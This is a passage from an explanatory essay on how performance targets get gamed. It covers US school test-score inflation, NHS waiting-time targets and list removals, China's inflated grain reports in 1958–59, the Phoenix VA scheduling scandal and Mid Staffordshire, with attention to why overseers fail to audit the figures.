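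The two tests also showed different racial gaps. On NAEP the average black fourth-grader was a full standard deviation behind the average white one in reading in 1998, and the gap had grown slightly in four years. On the state test the gap was about half as large and shrinking fast. Some of this apparent narrowing may have occurred because the state test was too easy for the strongest pupils, who could not score above the maximum, but that would also have made the overall gains on the test look smaller than they were. Klein and colleagues thought it plausible that schools with many poor and minority pupils were spending the most time on narrow preparation, which would mean that scores were most inflated where officials most wanted to see improvement.

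Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well in mathematics on the state test tended to do well on the researchers' mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. But the correlation between school averages on those two tests was 0.02, so a school's state result was almost no help in predicting its result on the other test. School averages on the researchers' three tests correlated with one another at 0.71 or more. One would expect this pattern if some schools coached much harder than others, but 20 schools that were not chosen to be representative are weak evidence about Texas.

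Two tests never cover exactly the same content, so even a real gain on one will not appear in full on the other. CRESST (2003), a research centre on testing, therefore considers a simple comparison of trends useful only when the difference between them is very large. The difference in Kentucky's reading scores is clearly large enough. In Texas, the state test exaggerated the improvement in fourth-grade mathematics, but the improvement was still substantial. NAEP scores there rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, considerably faster than in the country as a whole.

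Accountability seems to have produced real gains elsewhere too. The federal No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, required every state to test pupils and impose consequences on schools that fell short. The economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) compared states where these requirements were new with states that already had similar systems. They used scores from NAEP, a separate national test, so that coaching for the state tests would not distort the result. They estimated that the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007, but found no such improvement in reading.

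### Pupils near the pass mark

Under that law, schools were judged mainly by the percentage of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and three pupils would score 30, 58 and 85 without extra help. If a teacher spends her spare hours raising the first pupil to 50, the school's pass rate doesn't change, although he has learned a great deal. Raising the second pupil's score by two points adds a pass, and the third will pass anyway. Schools called pupils like the second "bubble students", according to Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools*.

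Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010) looked for this pattern in Chicago. They compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, just after the law came in, with earlier pupils who had the same third-grade scores but took the fifth-grade test before the law. Pupils in the middle of the distribution scored noticeably higher under the new rules. The weakest pupils scored no higher, and in some comparisons slightly lower. An earlier Chicago reform that also set pass marks had produced a similar pattern.

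These gains could be entirely real for the pupils who made them. The harm was to children the school had no incentive to help, and comparing average scores with NAEP results would not reveal it. Rewarding every point of improvement would remove the extra reward for getting a pupil over the pass mark, but schools would then favour the pupils who could improve with the least effort. A VoxEU column on these findings expresses doubt that anyone could design a scoring rule that gave teachers no incentive to favour some kinds of pupil over others.

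### Did the pupils do better as adults?

Earnings and degrees are useful audit measures because no school can coach a pupil for them, though they take years to observe. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014) linked school records from a large American city to tax records. They estimated each teacher's "value added", meaning how much better pupils scored than expected from their earlier results and backgrounds. Pupils who spent one year with a teacher whose value added was one standard deviation above average earned about 1.3 per cent more at age 28 and were more likely to go to college.

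Teachers who seemed better might just have been teaching children who would have done well anyway. To test this, the economists studied teachers who moved to another school or grade, and found that pupils' scores changed about as much as the teachers' value added predicted. Jesse Rothstein, another economist, found in North Carolina data that pupils' prior preparation also changed when teachers moved, and he disputes how much of the long-run effect the teachers caused.

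Even taken at face value, the result shows only that score gains reflect something valuable when little depends on them. The city had mostly not been using these estimates to judge its teachers, and Chetty and colleagues warned that doing so could encourage teaching to the test. Goodhart's law is about this kind of relationship, which holds until someone uses it for control.

David Deming and colleagues (2016) studied what happened when Texas high schools came under pressure in the 1990s. The state rated schools by their pupils' pass rates and steadily raised the pass rate needed to avoid the lowest rating. The same school could therefore be safe one year and at risk of the lowest rating the next, which let the researchers compare pupils from different years within a school.

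When a Texas school was in danger of the lowest rating, its pupils scored higher on the state test. They were also more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25. Klein and colleagues found that gains in younger grades under the same testing programme were greatly exaggerated, so the pressure that inflated scores probably helped some pupils as well.

Pressure to win a better rating, by contrast, made no difference to later attainment or earnings across all pupils, and low-scoring pupils ended up with substantially less education and lower pay. Schools under this pressure seem to have put more low scorers into special education, which exempted their scores from the rating. A school just short of a good rating could reach it by exempting a few weak pupils, while a school in danger of the lowest rating usually had too many to exempt and had to teach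 them.

### The dispute over Mississippi

Sceptics suspect that Mississippi, too, removed pupils from the count. In 2013 the state's fourth-graders averaged 209 in reading on NAEP, 12 points below the average for American public schools. In 2024 they averaged 219, against 214 nationally. Schools cannot easily coach pupils for NAEP, but an average can still rise if the mix of pupils taking the test changes.

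A 2013 Mississippi law introduced teacher training, sent reading coaches to weak schools, and required most third-graders who failed a reading test to repeat the year. In *Illiteracy is a policy choice* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper treated Mississippi's progress as real and urged other states to copy it. Howard Wainer, Irina Grabovsky and Daniel Robinson responded to such claims in the statistics magazine *Significance*, arguing that much of the gain comes from holding back the weakest readers before they take the fourth-grade test.

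Pupils who repeat third grade reach fourth grade a year later, and NAEP samples them then. In a typical year they replace a similar number of pupils who have just been held back. Permanently removing the lowest-scoring tenth from the test would raise the average by about 7 points, most of the 10-point gain, but retention only gives that tenth an extra year of age and schooling before they take it. In the national figures that Klein and colleagues give, reading averages rose by about 12 to 14 points a year between fourth and eighth grade. At that rate, an extra year for one pupil in ten would add little more than a point to the average. Younger children may progress twice as fast, but the extra year would still account for only about 3 of the 10 points.

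The timing is also evidence against the sceptics' view. Mississippi's average had already reached 214 in early 2015, and schools did not hold back the first third-graders under the law until later that year. So half of the gain came before holding students back could have changed who took the test.

The results for older pupils are less encouraging. Mississippi's eighth-graders averaged 253 in reading in both 2013 and 2024. The national average fell by about 9 points over that period, so Mississippi did better than most states. The pandemic also interrupted the schooling of the pupils tested in 2024. The fourth-grade improvement is probably mostly real, but Mississippi's eighth-graders do not yet read better than those of a decade earlier.

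## Meeting the time limit: hospital waiting-time targets

Hospitals measure a wait by recording when it starts and ends, which looks easier than measuring learning. But someone has to decide which events count as the start and end, and staff can sometimes change when those events happen without treating anyone sooner.

### England's star ratings

The National Health Service (NHS) provides most health care in Britain, funded by taxes and free to patients. In the 1990s some people waited more than 18 months for an operation. From 2001 the government gave NHS hospital trusts in England (organisations that run one or more hospitals) a yearly rating of zero to three stars, and it later rated ambulance trusts too. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, report that trusts with three stars won more freedom from central control, while a trust that failed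 a few "key targets" risked getting no stars and its chief executive risked dismissal.

Three of the key targets were time limits. Emergency departments had to deal with 90 per cent of patients within four hours from March 2003, and 98 per cent from January 2005. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By the end of March 2001, nobody was to wait more than 18 months for a planned hospital admission. That limit fell by three months a year to nine months in 2004, then to six at the end of 2005.

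This falling limit avoided two of the problems Soviet planners had created. The government announced the schedule in advance instead of basing it on each hospital's results, so there was no ratchet effect. Hospitals also had less reason to let patients pile up just under the limit, because someone who had waited 11 months when the limit was 12 would soon be over the limit when it fell to nine.

### When each clock starts and stops

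| Limit | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours in the emergency department | Patient enters the department | Admission, discharge or transfer |
| 12 hours for a bed | Emergency admission | Patient is in a hospital bed |
| Eight minutes for an ambulance | Around the time of the call (the rule was ambiguous) | Ambulance reaches the patient |
| First outpatient appointment | Family doctor refers the patient | First appointment with a specialist |
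| Planned admission | Specialist decides to admit | Admission, leaving out any time suspended |

A hospital could shorten its recorded emergency waits by starting the clock later. According to Bevan and Hood, some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A patient who spends 50 minutes in the ambulance and 3 hours 50 minutes indoors has waited 4 hours 40 minutes, but the hospital has met its target. An ambulance crew waiting outside also cannot answer another call, and Bevan and Hood cite a case in which someone died.

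With the 12-hour limit, it was easier to change when the recorded wait ended. Some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, which stopped the clock while the patient was still on a trolley.

The Commission for Health Improvement, an NHS inspectorate, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had afterwards "corrected" their response times to under eight minutes, the limit for life-threatening calls. The share of emergency calls logged as life-threatening also varied between trusts, from fewer than 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent. There were strong allegations that some trusts had moved depots from the countryside to towns. This would have let crews reach more patients within eight minutes, so the improvement in the figures would have been real, but people in rural areas would have waited longer.

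Hospitals counted the wait for a planned admission only while the patient was on the "active" list. They could suspend someone who was not well enough for surgery or could not attend, so a patient who waited 14 months, three of them suspended, counted as waiting 11. This was reasonable if the patient was abroad for those three months, but a hospital close to its limit had a motive to find grounds for suspending people. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had adjusted their lists inappropriately, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed a wrong procedure, while other cases looked like deliberate manipulation.

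Follow-up appointments had no time limit. The eye service at a Bristol hospital met its limit for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, where doctors can notice that a patient's sight is getting worse. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. New patients did see a specialist sooner, and nobody needed to falsify a record. The hospital had moved effort to the work that the target measured, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

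### Official figures and patients' answers

Official figures showed large improvements in all three waits. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in April to June 2004, although more people were coming. Of the 17 ambulance trusts with comparable data, one met the eight-minute target in the year to March 2000, and 14 met it five years later. The number of people in England waiting more than a year for admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005.

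Other parts of the UK, which did not use star ratings, did worse. The Welsh ambulance service had the same eight-minute target, but its success rate stayed at about 50 per cent from 2001 to 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially waited more than a year for admission, but Bevan and Hood report that 10 per cent of the waiting list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland had waited that long.

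In 2004–05 hospitals in England reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey said they had. Any of the four situations that can produce a good figure might explain the 96 per cent.

Lying by hospitals is only one possible explanation for this 19-point gap. Patients can misremember how long they waited, and those held in an ambulance would naturally include that time. Doctors also told the British Medical Association that hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance, so the official figure could have been accurate for that period and the survey accurate for the rest of the year. In 2002–03, only 69 per cent of surveyed patients had reported leaving within four hours. The survey, an audit measure, therefore also showed an improvement, though a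 smaller one than the official figures suggested.

Inspections of the records also produced mixed results. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts. It found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. After checking 55 trusts for a later report, it concluded that the errors were not large enough to undermine the national trends. But comparing records with one another doesn't reveal how long a patient spent in an ambulance before the clock started.

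### A pile-up just under the limit

Researchers can look for signs of gaming in the recorded times. If nobody pays attention to an eight-minute limit, the number of ambulance responses should fall gradually from one interval to the next. At some trusts, inspectors found a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it, a pattern economists call bunching.

To measure the effect of a time limit, researchers estimate how many responses there would have been just before and just after the limit if it didn't exist. Suppose the pattern of response times well below and well above the limit suggests 400 responses in the last minute before it and 350 in the minute after, but the records show 600 and 150. That is 200 more than expected before the limit and 200 fewer after it, so the limit has probably moved about 200 responses.

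Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, applied this method to the four-hour limit, using records of 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They sorted visits into ten-minute intervals and fitted the equation

$$c_j=\sum_{i=0}^{10}\beta_i\,w_j^{\,i}+\sum_{k}\gamma_k\,\mathbf{1}[w_j=k]+u_j$$

Here c is the number of patients who left in interval j, w is the length of their stay, and u is leftover variation. The first sum is a smooth curve. The second gives every interval between 180 and 400 minutes its own adjustment, so that those intervals do not affect the curve. The curve's height in that range is an estimate of how many patients would have left at each point without the limit. Gruber and colleagues chose 400 minutes as the upper end because the excess before four hours then equals the shortfall after it.

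The result counts the cases that moved but does not show how. The same 200 responses could appear under eight minutes because crews drove faster or because a clerk changed 8 minutes 30 seconds to 7 minutes 59. The clerk is the more likely explanation for ambulances, since a crew can hardly arrange to arrive seconds before the limit again and again. Emergency department staff have much more control over when a patient leaves. Many departments have screens that change colour when a patient has been there for three hours, and employ someone to watch the clock. They can produce a large spike in departures at four hours by hurrying.

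Gruber and colleagues offer evidence that most of the spike at four hours was genuine. In honest records, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often as the last digit of a time in minutes, whereas people who invent times tend to favour certain digits. By this test, staff had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of records, though a careful forger could pass it. Widespread falsification, even if careful, is also hard to reconcile with the 23 per cent of hospitals that missed the target in 2011–12 by less than two percentage points, since many could presumably have avoided a fine by falsifying a few more records.

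### Did the targets shorten waits?

To find out whether star ratings caused the fall in waits for planned admission, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland. The two countries had much the same health policy until 1999, when the Scottish government took charge of its own. They estimated

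$$\text{effect}=(\text{England after}-\text{England before})-(\text{Scotland after}-\text{Scotland before})$$

This removes any lasting difference between the countries and any change that affected both equally. It is valid only if, without the targets, waits in England would have followed the Scottish trend.

The countries' governments counted different people, so their figures had to be made comparable first. Scotland's published list left out patients who had postponed treatment and those whom doctors judged low priority. In December 2002 nearly 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the published list included fewer than 79,000 of them. Scotland appeared to meet its 12-month limit under its own rules, but would have missed it under England's.

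Propper and colleagues therefore also used hospital discharge records, which give the full time between the decision to admit a patient and the admission, including any suspension. Neither government judged hospitals by these records, so they are a good audit measure, although they omit people who left the list without treatment. English waits fell less clearly in the discharge records than on the published list, possibly because of how suspended patients were handled, but still improved relative to Scotland. The share of people waiting more than six months fell by about 20 per cent, more than nine months by 35 per cent, and more than a year by 60 per cent.

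A second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), estimates that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile, which nine in ten patients do not exceed, by 55 days. The wait at the 10th percentile rose by about a day.

Most of the 13 days comes from Scotland, where the average wait rose by about 12 days after allowing for a common trend, while England's hardly changed. The result therefore depends on whether English waits would also have grown without the targets. They probably would have, because the two countries' waits had followed similar trends before 1999, and waits in Wales and Northern Ireland grew afterwards. English health spending was also rising, but the effect on long waits remained when the researchers controlled for it.

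English hospitals also seem to have achieved this by treating more people. Planned admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, with no apparent cut in emergency admissions or in the time patients spent in hospital. The researchers found no sign that more patients died or that urgent cases waited longer. They found that hospitals manipulated their lists to some extent by suspending and removing patients, but concluded from their quality measures that this did no harm. But those measures were mainly death rates, which would not have revealed the patients in Bristol who lost their sight.

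Scotland's later experience supports the case for targets. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's later research, reports that Scotland caught up with England after it began holding its health service more strictly to account. The summary also lists ambulance response times among the measures that gaming cannot easily distort, which is hard to reconcile with the corrected times at a third of trusts.

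### Did the four-hour limit save lives?

Patients want more from an emergency department than a short wait. By 2011 the target was for 95 per cent of patients to leave the department within the time limit. A hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined the equivalent of about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Doctors might have met the target by rushing patients out.

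Gruber and colleagues estimate that the limit shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those who left within four hours only because of the limit.

It is harder to tell whether these patients did better, because people who stay longer tend to be sicker. Suppose that without a limit 2 per cent of patients who leave between three and four hours die within a month, compared with 4 per cent of those who leave later. The limit now moves some of the later patients forward, until they make up 40 per cent of the earlier group. If the limit had no effect on anyone's health, the death rate in that group would rise to

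$$0.6\times 2\%+0.4\times 4\%=2.8\%$$

If only 2.4 per cent of them die, the limit has apparently prevented one death in seven, even though the group's death rate has risen.

With the real data, Gruber and colleagues found that the 30-day death rate was 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent, lower than expected. The journal version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), also gives 14 per cent. They estimate that 17,800 patients in 2012–13 survived for at least a month because of the limit. After a year, the reduction was about 3 per cent of deaths in the group. The percentage is smaller mostly because many more patients die of something over a whole year, and the number of lives saved had fallen only slightly.

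The same doctors were also gaming the limit. Their patients' chance of admission to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12 per cent, but procedures and days spent in hospital did not increase significantly. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been placeholders, made to meet the time limit. They helped raise the government's payments for these patients by about 5 per cent.

Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to see whether faster care or the extra admissions had saved lives. Waiting times and deaths fell more among patients with more severe diagnoses, but admissions did not rise more. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, yet deaths fell by about as much. Both comparisons suggest that faster care saved lives. The results by condition also suggest this, because the largest effects were in patients with blood poisoning or strokes, for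 whom minutes matter, while deaths from cancer did not change significantly.

The method assumes that the patients whom staff moved forward were typical of those who would have stayed past four hours. They were typical in age and in how often they arrived by ambulance, but they had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too low. The method also assumes that the limit did not affect people who left within three hours. If doctors had neglected them to deal with patients close to the limit, their waits should have jumped when many others were nearing four hours, but they did not. The data do not include patients still in ambulances outside.

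A separate study of more than five million patients in England between 2016 and 2018 also links delay to deaths. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports that the study found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arriving. Some of these patients may have waited longer because they were harder to diagnose, so this is weaker evidence that the delay itself caused the deaths.

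### Removing people from the list, 2025–2026

The limit for planned treatment kept falling and reached 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. It now covers the time from referral to treatment, and the NHS has long been far from meeting it. Health & Protection's *NHS wait list falls to 7.29m* reports that the waiting list had 7.29 million cases at the end of December 2025. These cases represented about 6.2 million people, since some were waiting for more than one treatment.

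The government set an interim target for 65 per cent of patients to be waiting less than 18 weeks by March 2026. The NHS met it, but Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of the progress since April 2025 came in the last two months, helped by £120 million in short-term funding. Progress stalled in April 2026 and the list grew again, according to Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026).

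Hospitals can also shorten the list through "validation", which means checking records and removing people who should not be there, such as those who have already had treatment, are listed twice or no longer want an operation. LBC reports that some of the patients removed had failed to answer text messages, and that hospitals receive £33 for each removal. If so, a hospital earns nothing for checking a record and finding that the patient still needs treatment. The payments came to £32.535 million in 2025–26, according to *Annex Waiting Lists and Unreported Removals* (2026), an MP's submission on the statistics regulator's website. At £33 each, that would cover about 986,000 removals.

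Nobody outside the NHS can say how much of the fall in the list is due to validation. Analysts instead work out "unreported removals", which are whatever is left over when the list does not add up:

$$\text{unreported removals}=\text{opening list}+\text{new referrals}-\text{completed cases}-\text{closing list}$$

The result includes validation, but also treated patients whom staff were late in taking off the list, and quirks of reporting and software.

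Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* counts 4.6 million unreported removals in the 18 months after Labour took office in July 2024, up from 4.3 million in the 18 months before. It attributes 17 per cent of the list's "change in direction" to this increase and 83 per cent to more treatment. But it calculates that without the increase the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000, so the extra removals account for two-thirds of the fall.

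Removals can be a small share of the extra departures from a waiting list and still account for most or all of the improvement, because new referrals cancel out much of the extra treatment. Suppose a hospital treats 100 more patients than before, receives 100 more referrals and removes 20 more names. Its list is 20 shorter than it would have been. A minister could correctly say that removals made up 17 per cent of the extra departures, while a critic could also correctly say that they accounted for the whole improvement.

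The government used the first kind of comparison. Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* reports its reply that, over the latest year, the NHS completed 55,000 more cases a month while validation removed only 13,500 more. Independent analysts used the second. In August 2025 HSJ (2025), a magazine for health managers, reported on research by QualityWatch, a joint project of two think tanks, the Health Foundation and the Nuffield Trust. The research concluded that more treatment did not account for most of the fall up to then. Nuffield Trust (2025) said more mildly that the fall was "not wholly due" to more appointments. The research came soon after a national validation exercise in April and May, so its result may not hold for later months. Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall* found that unreported removals were not particularly high in November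 or December.

Removals on this scale are not new. The government says that reported treatment accounted for 85.6 per cent of departures from the list in November 2025, up from 80 to 81 per cent before the pandemic, so the share of unreported removals has fallen. It also says that many of the patients removed this way had already been treated.

Removing a patient who has already been treated makes the list more accurate, but it doesn't get anyone treated sooner, and it makes comparisons with last year's uncorrected list misleading. The list also gets shorter when someone is removed for missing a text message, even if they still need an operation and are still waiting for it. The published totals do not show how many removals were of each kind. NHS England, which runs the service, now publishes the number of unreported removals and planned to study the reasons for them in summer and autumn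 2026. According to the MP's submission, it has not published whether patients knew they had been removed or how many later returned to the list. A survey firm could estimate how many still need treatment by asking a random sample of the people removed.

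## Why superiors accept false good news

Overseers often do not survey burglary victims or patients removed from a waiting list, even though such surveys would cost little compared with the services they would check. An overseer may have no reason to doubt a false figure, or may have a reason but prefer not to find out. In the second case, better evidence will not help much unless somebody else acts on it.

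### What an overseer gains and loses by checking

Suppose the police chief in the burglary example has promised the mayor fewer burglaries. If he discovers that a precinct hid 55 of them, he has to admit to the mayor that he failed too. Soviet supervisors were in the same position, and they went along with gaming or even encouraged it, as Bevan and Hood note.

Let p be the chance, in the chief's opinion, that the figures are false. If they are, finding out gains him B, because he can fix the problem early, and costs him L in blame. An audit costs c whatever it finds. Checking pays only if

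$$p\,(B-L) > c$$

If B is 20, L is 5 and c is 1, he should check once he thinks there is more than about a 7 per cent chance that the figures are false. If the blame, L, is 25 instead, no audit is worthwhile, and the more he suspects, the more he expects to lose by looking. An overseer's response to a credible warning is therefore evidence of whether he has been deceived or prefers not to know, because a deceived overseer will usually look harder, while one who prefers not to know will find a reason not to.

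A chief who audits his commanders has to pay the auditor, and he also risks losing the goodwill he needs to meet next year's target, because a commander whose files he has searched may do him fewer favours. If he humiliates people who bring him bad numbers, as some commanders in Washington said their chief did, he will also hear fewer warnings.

A met target also makes a superior less suspicious. A police chief who can audit only one precinct in ten will probably choose one that missed its target. But the best reports tend to contain the largest errors in the precinct's favour, so he skips the precincts that most need an audit.

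Bevan and Hood found an "audit hole" of this kind in the English health service. Hospitals supplied much of the data behind their own star ratings, and nobody systematically audited it. Central units ran some checks for completeness and consistency, but a careful forger could pass them. Evidence of gaming mostly emerged by chance, from unrelated inquiries or anecdotes. Five of the nine trusts that had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists were discovered only after pressure from outsiders.

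Bevan and Hood say a suspicious reader could see the gap in auditing as a "Nelson's eye" game, named after the British admiral who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye so that he would not see an order to withdraw. Ministers wanted better figures to announce, and an audit could only have made the figures look worse. That gave them a motive to leave the gap, but it doesn't prove that anyone left it on purpose.

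### China's grain reports, 1958–1959

In 1958 China's leaders began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country within a few years, and merged farms into huge communes. Mao Zedong, who led the Communist Party, expected record harvests, and local officials competed to announce them. In September, Huanjiang county in the south claimed a rice yield of nearly 1,000 tons per hectare from one field, several hundred times a normal crop. Officials had moved ripe plants from other fields into that one.

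Villagers and commune leaders knew roughly how much grain they had. Their reports passed through brigades, communes, counties, prefectures and provinces, and at each level an official who reported less than his neighbours risked being criticised as a "rightist". By late 1958 the reported national harvest had reached about 450 million tons, but the government later put the true figure at about 200 million. Officials at the five levels could have produced that gap by each adding a little under 18 per cent. Some people told much bigger lies, but the gap didn't require them. Local party committees had also taken control of statistical work, so statisticians answered to the people whose reports they were supposed to check.

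Mao did not fully believe the reports. The leadership published a figure of 375 million tons, a sixth below the reported total, but the true figure was less than half that total. In August 1959 the leadership cut its figure to 250 million, which was still a quarter too high.

By then the government had already acted on the false harvest. Communal kitchens had served free meals without limit and used up stocks. Officials reduced the area sown with grain by about 9 per cent in 1959, partly because such high yields seemed to need less land. Grain exports roughly doubled between 1957 and 1959. The state also took more grain from the villages as the harvest fell. The official statistics published later give these amounts, in millions of tons:

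| Year | Harvest | Taken by the state, after resales to villages | Left in the countryside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 34 | 161 |
| 1958 | 200 | 42 | 158 |
| 1959 | 170 | 48 | 122 |

Villages had 39 million tons less in 1959 than two years earlier, 25 million because the harvest was smaller and 14 million because the state bought more. Part of the drop in the harvest was also due to false reports, which had led officials to tell farmers to sow less.

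Collectors found less grain than had been reported. In early 1959, Zhao Ziyang, a party official in Guangdong province, reported that villagers were hiding grain, and Mao endorsed this explanation rather than concluding that the earlier reports were false. Some villagers were hiding grain, but an official who believed that hoarding was widespread could treat any shortage as further proof of it, and collectors searched homes for grain that did not exist.

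Mao's behaviour was inconsistent. In April 1959 he wrote to local officials urging them to report only what they had really harvested. In July his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in a private letter to him. Mao had Peng dismissed, and the party began a campaign against "right opportunists" shortly before the autumn grain collection. Mao may have been deceived in 1958, but Peng's letter gave him a credible warning in 1959. Historians still disagree about how much he knew of the starvation that followed.

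Most estimates of the death toll lie between 15 million and 45 million. They vary so much because the records missed many deaths and because scholars disagree about how many people would have died anyway. A few Chinese scholars argue for a far lower number.

Scholars also disagree about how much false reporting contributed to the famine. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that China produced enough food in 1959 to prevent famine, and that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per head. They attribute this to a procurement system that could not easily respond when harvests fell short of planners' expectations. Such a system could cause a famine even if nobody lied. James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) instead emphasise career incentives, having found that the state took more grain in provinces whose leaders were alternate members of the party's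 Central Committee and could hope for promotion to full membership. Bad weather and the diversion of farm workers into steelmaking also reduced the harvest.

### The waiting lists in Phoenix, 2014

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. In early 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments at its Phoenix hospital system. The VA Office of Inspector General investigated and published its findings that August in *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014).

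The director in Phoenix, Sharon Helman, had made faster access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal". One measure was the number of days until the third open slot in a doctor's diary, with a target of seven. This figure falls if the hospital hires more doctors or if clerks stop putting new patients in the diary. Between February and May 2013, the average for new patients fell from 111 days to about 18, while schedulers held back requests. By August it had fallen to about 12 days, and about 1,200 veterans were on an electronic list waiting for someone to give them an appointment.

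Clerks also changed the date from which waits were counted. The department measured some waits from the date the patient wanted to be seen. If the first free date was in six weeks, a clerk could enter that as the date the patient wanted and record a wait of zero. Investigators interviewed 79 staff, and 30 said they had entered wrong dates that produced false waits of zero days. For new patients, the count started only when a clerk created the appointment or added them to the electronic list. A veteran who waited ten weeks for a clerk to do this and then saw a doctor two weeks later would have a recorded wait of 14 days instead of 84.

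Both doctors and managers had financial incentives. Part of a primary care doctor's performance pay depended on the third open slot, and one doctor complained of scoring 0 out of 10 on it. Helman claimed in her self-assessment that half of new patients had been seen within 14 days. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated from a sample of records that the true share over the year was 13 per cent. The department had awarded her a bonus of about $8,500 but withdrew it in May 2014 as the scandal grew.

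An interim report in May counted 1,700 veterans who were waiting but not on the electronic list, according to IAVA (2014), a veterans' organisation. By August the inspector general had found more than 3,500 such veterans, many of them on what investigators called unofficial lists, including printouts that clerks kept in their desks. About 1,400 were properly on the electronic list. Officials in Washington saw fewer than 300 veterans on the Phoenix list in the national database because of a data-entry fault, which technicians fixed within a day of Phoenix reporting it.

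That fault helped to deceive the people in Washington, but managers in Phoenix had plenty of warnings. The regional office had reported in January 2012 and again in May 2013 that Phoenix was breaking the scheduling rules. In July 2013, when the director's office announced "extraordinary" progress, a programme analyst replied that veterans were waiting 6 to 20 weeks before anyone created an appointment, and called this unethical. Eight days later, participants in an ethics meeting recommended publishing the length of the electronic list alongside the good news. Managers did not publish it because, they said, clinics were still introducing the list.

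Helman was familiar with this kind of trick. In 2012 she told her staff that she had heard doctors at a hospital she used to run telling clerks not to schedule veterans, and she urged her staff to speak up if anyone asked them to break the rules. The inspector general concluded that senior leaders in Phoenix knew of the unofficial lists and the delays. In May 2013 a senior official in Washington waived the requirement that hospital directors certify each year that they were following the scheduling rules, so officials there weren't simply deceived either.

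A hospital that reports short waits has a weak case for more doctors. One VA hospital's urology clinic lost two urologists in 2013 and replaced only one, and its staff began warning managers about the shortage that August. In January 2014 the hospital stopped its doctors from making new outpatient referrals to urology and closed 344 pending ones without working out how those patients would get care. Investigators checked 115 of the patients and found that 68 had not had a urology appointment. The other 47 were seen outside the VA, after an average of 167 days. The shortage of urologists would have caused delays anyway, but closing the referrals also meant that these patients were no longer counted as waiting.

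The inspector general's staff reviewed 3,409 patients, including 40 who had died while on the electronic list, and found clinically significant delays in the care of 28, six of whom had died. Another 17 patients had received poor care for reasons unrelated to delay, and 14 of them had died. The inspector general was "unable to conclusively assert" that the lack of timely, good care caused these deaths, which is weaker than saying it caused none. Members of Congress suspected that the office had softened its conclusion under pressure from the department. The office denied this, and at a hearing that September its officials accepted that delays might have contributed to some deaths.

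Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, resigned two days after the interim report, according to HMP Global Learning Network. By August the inspector general was investigating 93 VA sites, and the department had removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Consult Management Issues* says that about a year later, investigators received new allegations about how staff in Phoenix handled referrals.

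### Mid Staffordshire and its regulators

Between 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust in the English Midlands, went without proper washing, pain relief, or help with eating and drinking. Relatives and staff could see this. Helene Donnelly, an emergency nurse, told a public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis that senior nurses pressed colleagues to falsify records so that patients appeared to have left the department within four hours.

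The inquiry's 2013 report mostly blamed the trust's board. It said the board had pursued waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and "foundation" status, which gives a hospital more independence, "at the cost of delivering acceptable standards of care". Targets were therefore one of several causes, and it is hard to say how much of the harm they caused on their own.

Several organisations could have stopped the trust from getting foundation status. The Healthcare Commission, which inspected hospitals, relied heavily on the trust's own declarations that it met national standards. The regional health authority supported the application, and the Department of Health passed it on to Monitor, the regulator that made the decision. Monitor focused on finances and management and assumed that others had examined the quality of care. It approved the trust in February 2008. Weeks later the Healthcare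 Commission, worried by the hospital's death rates, opened an investigation.

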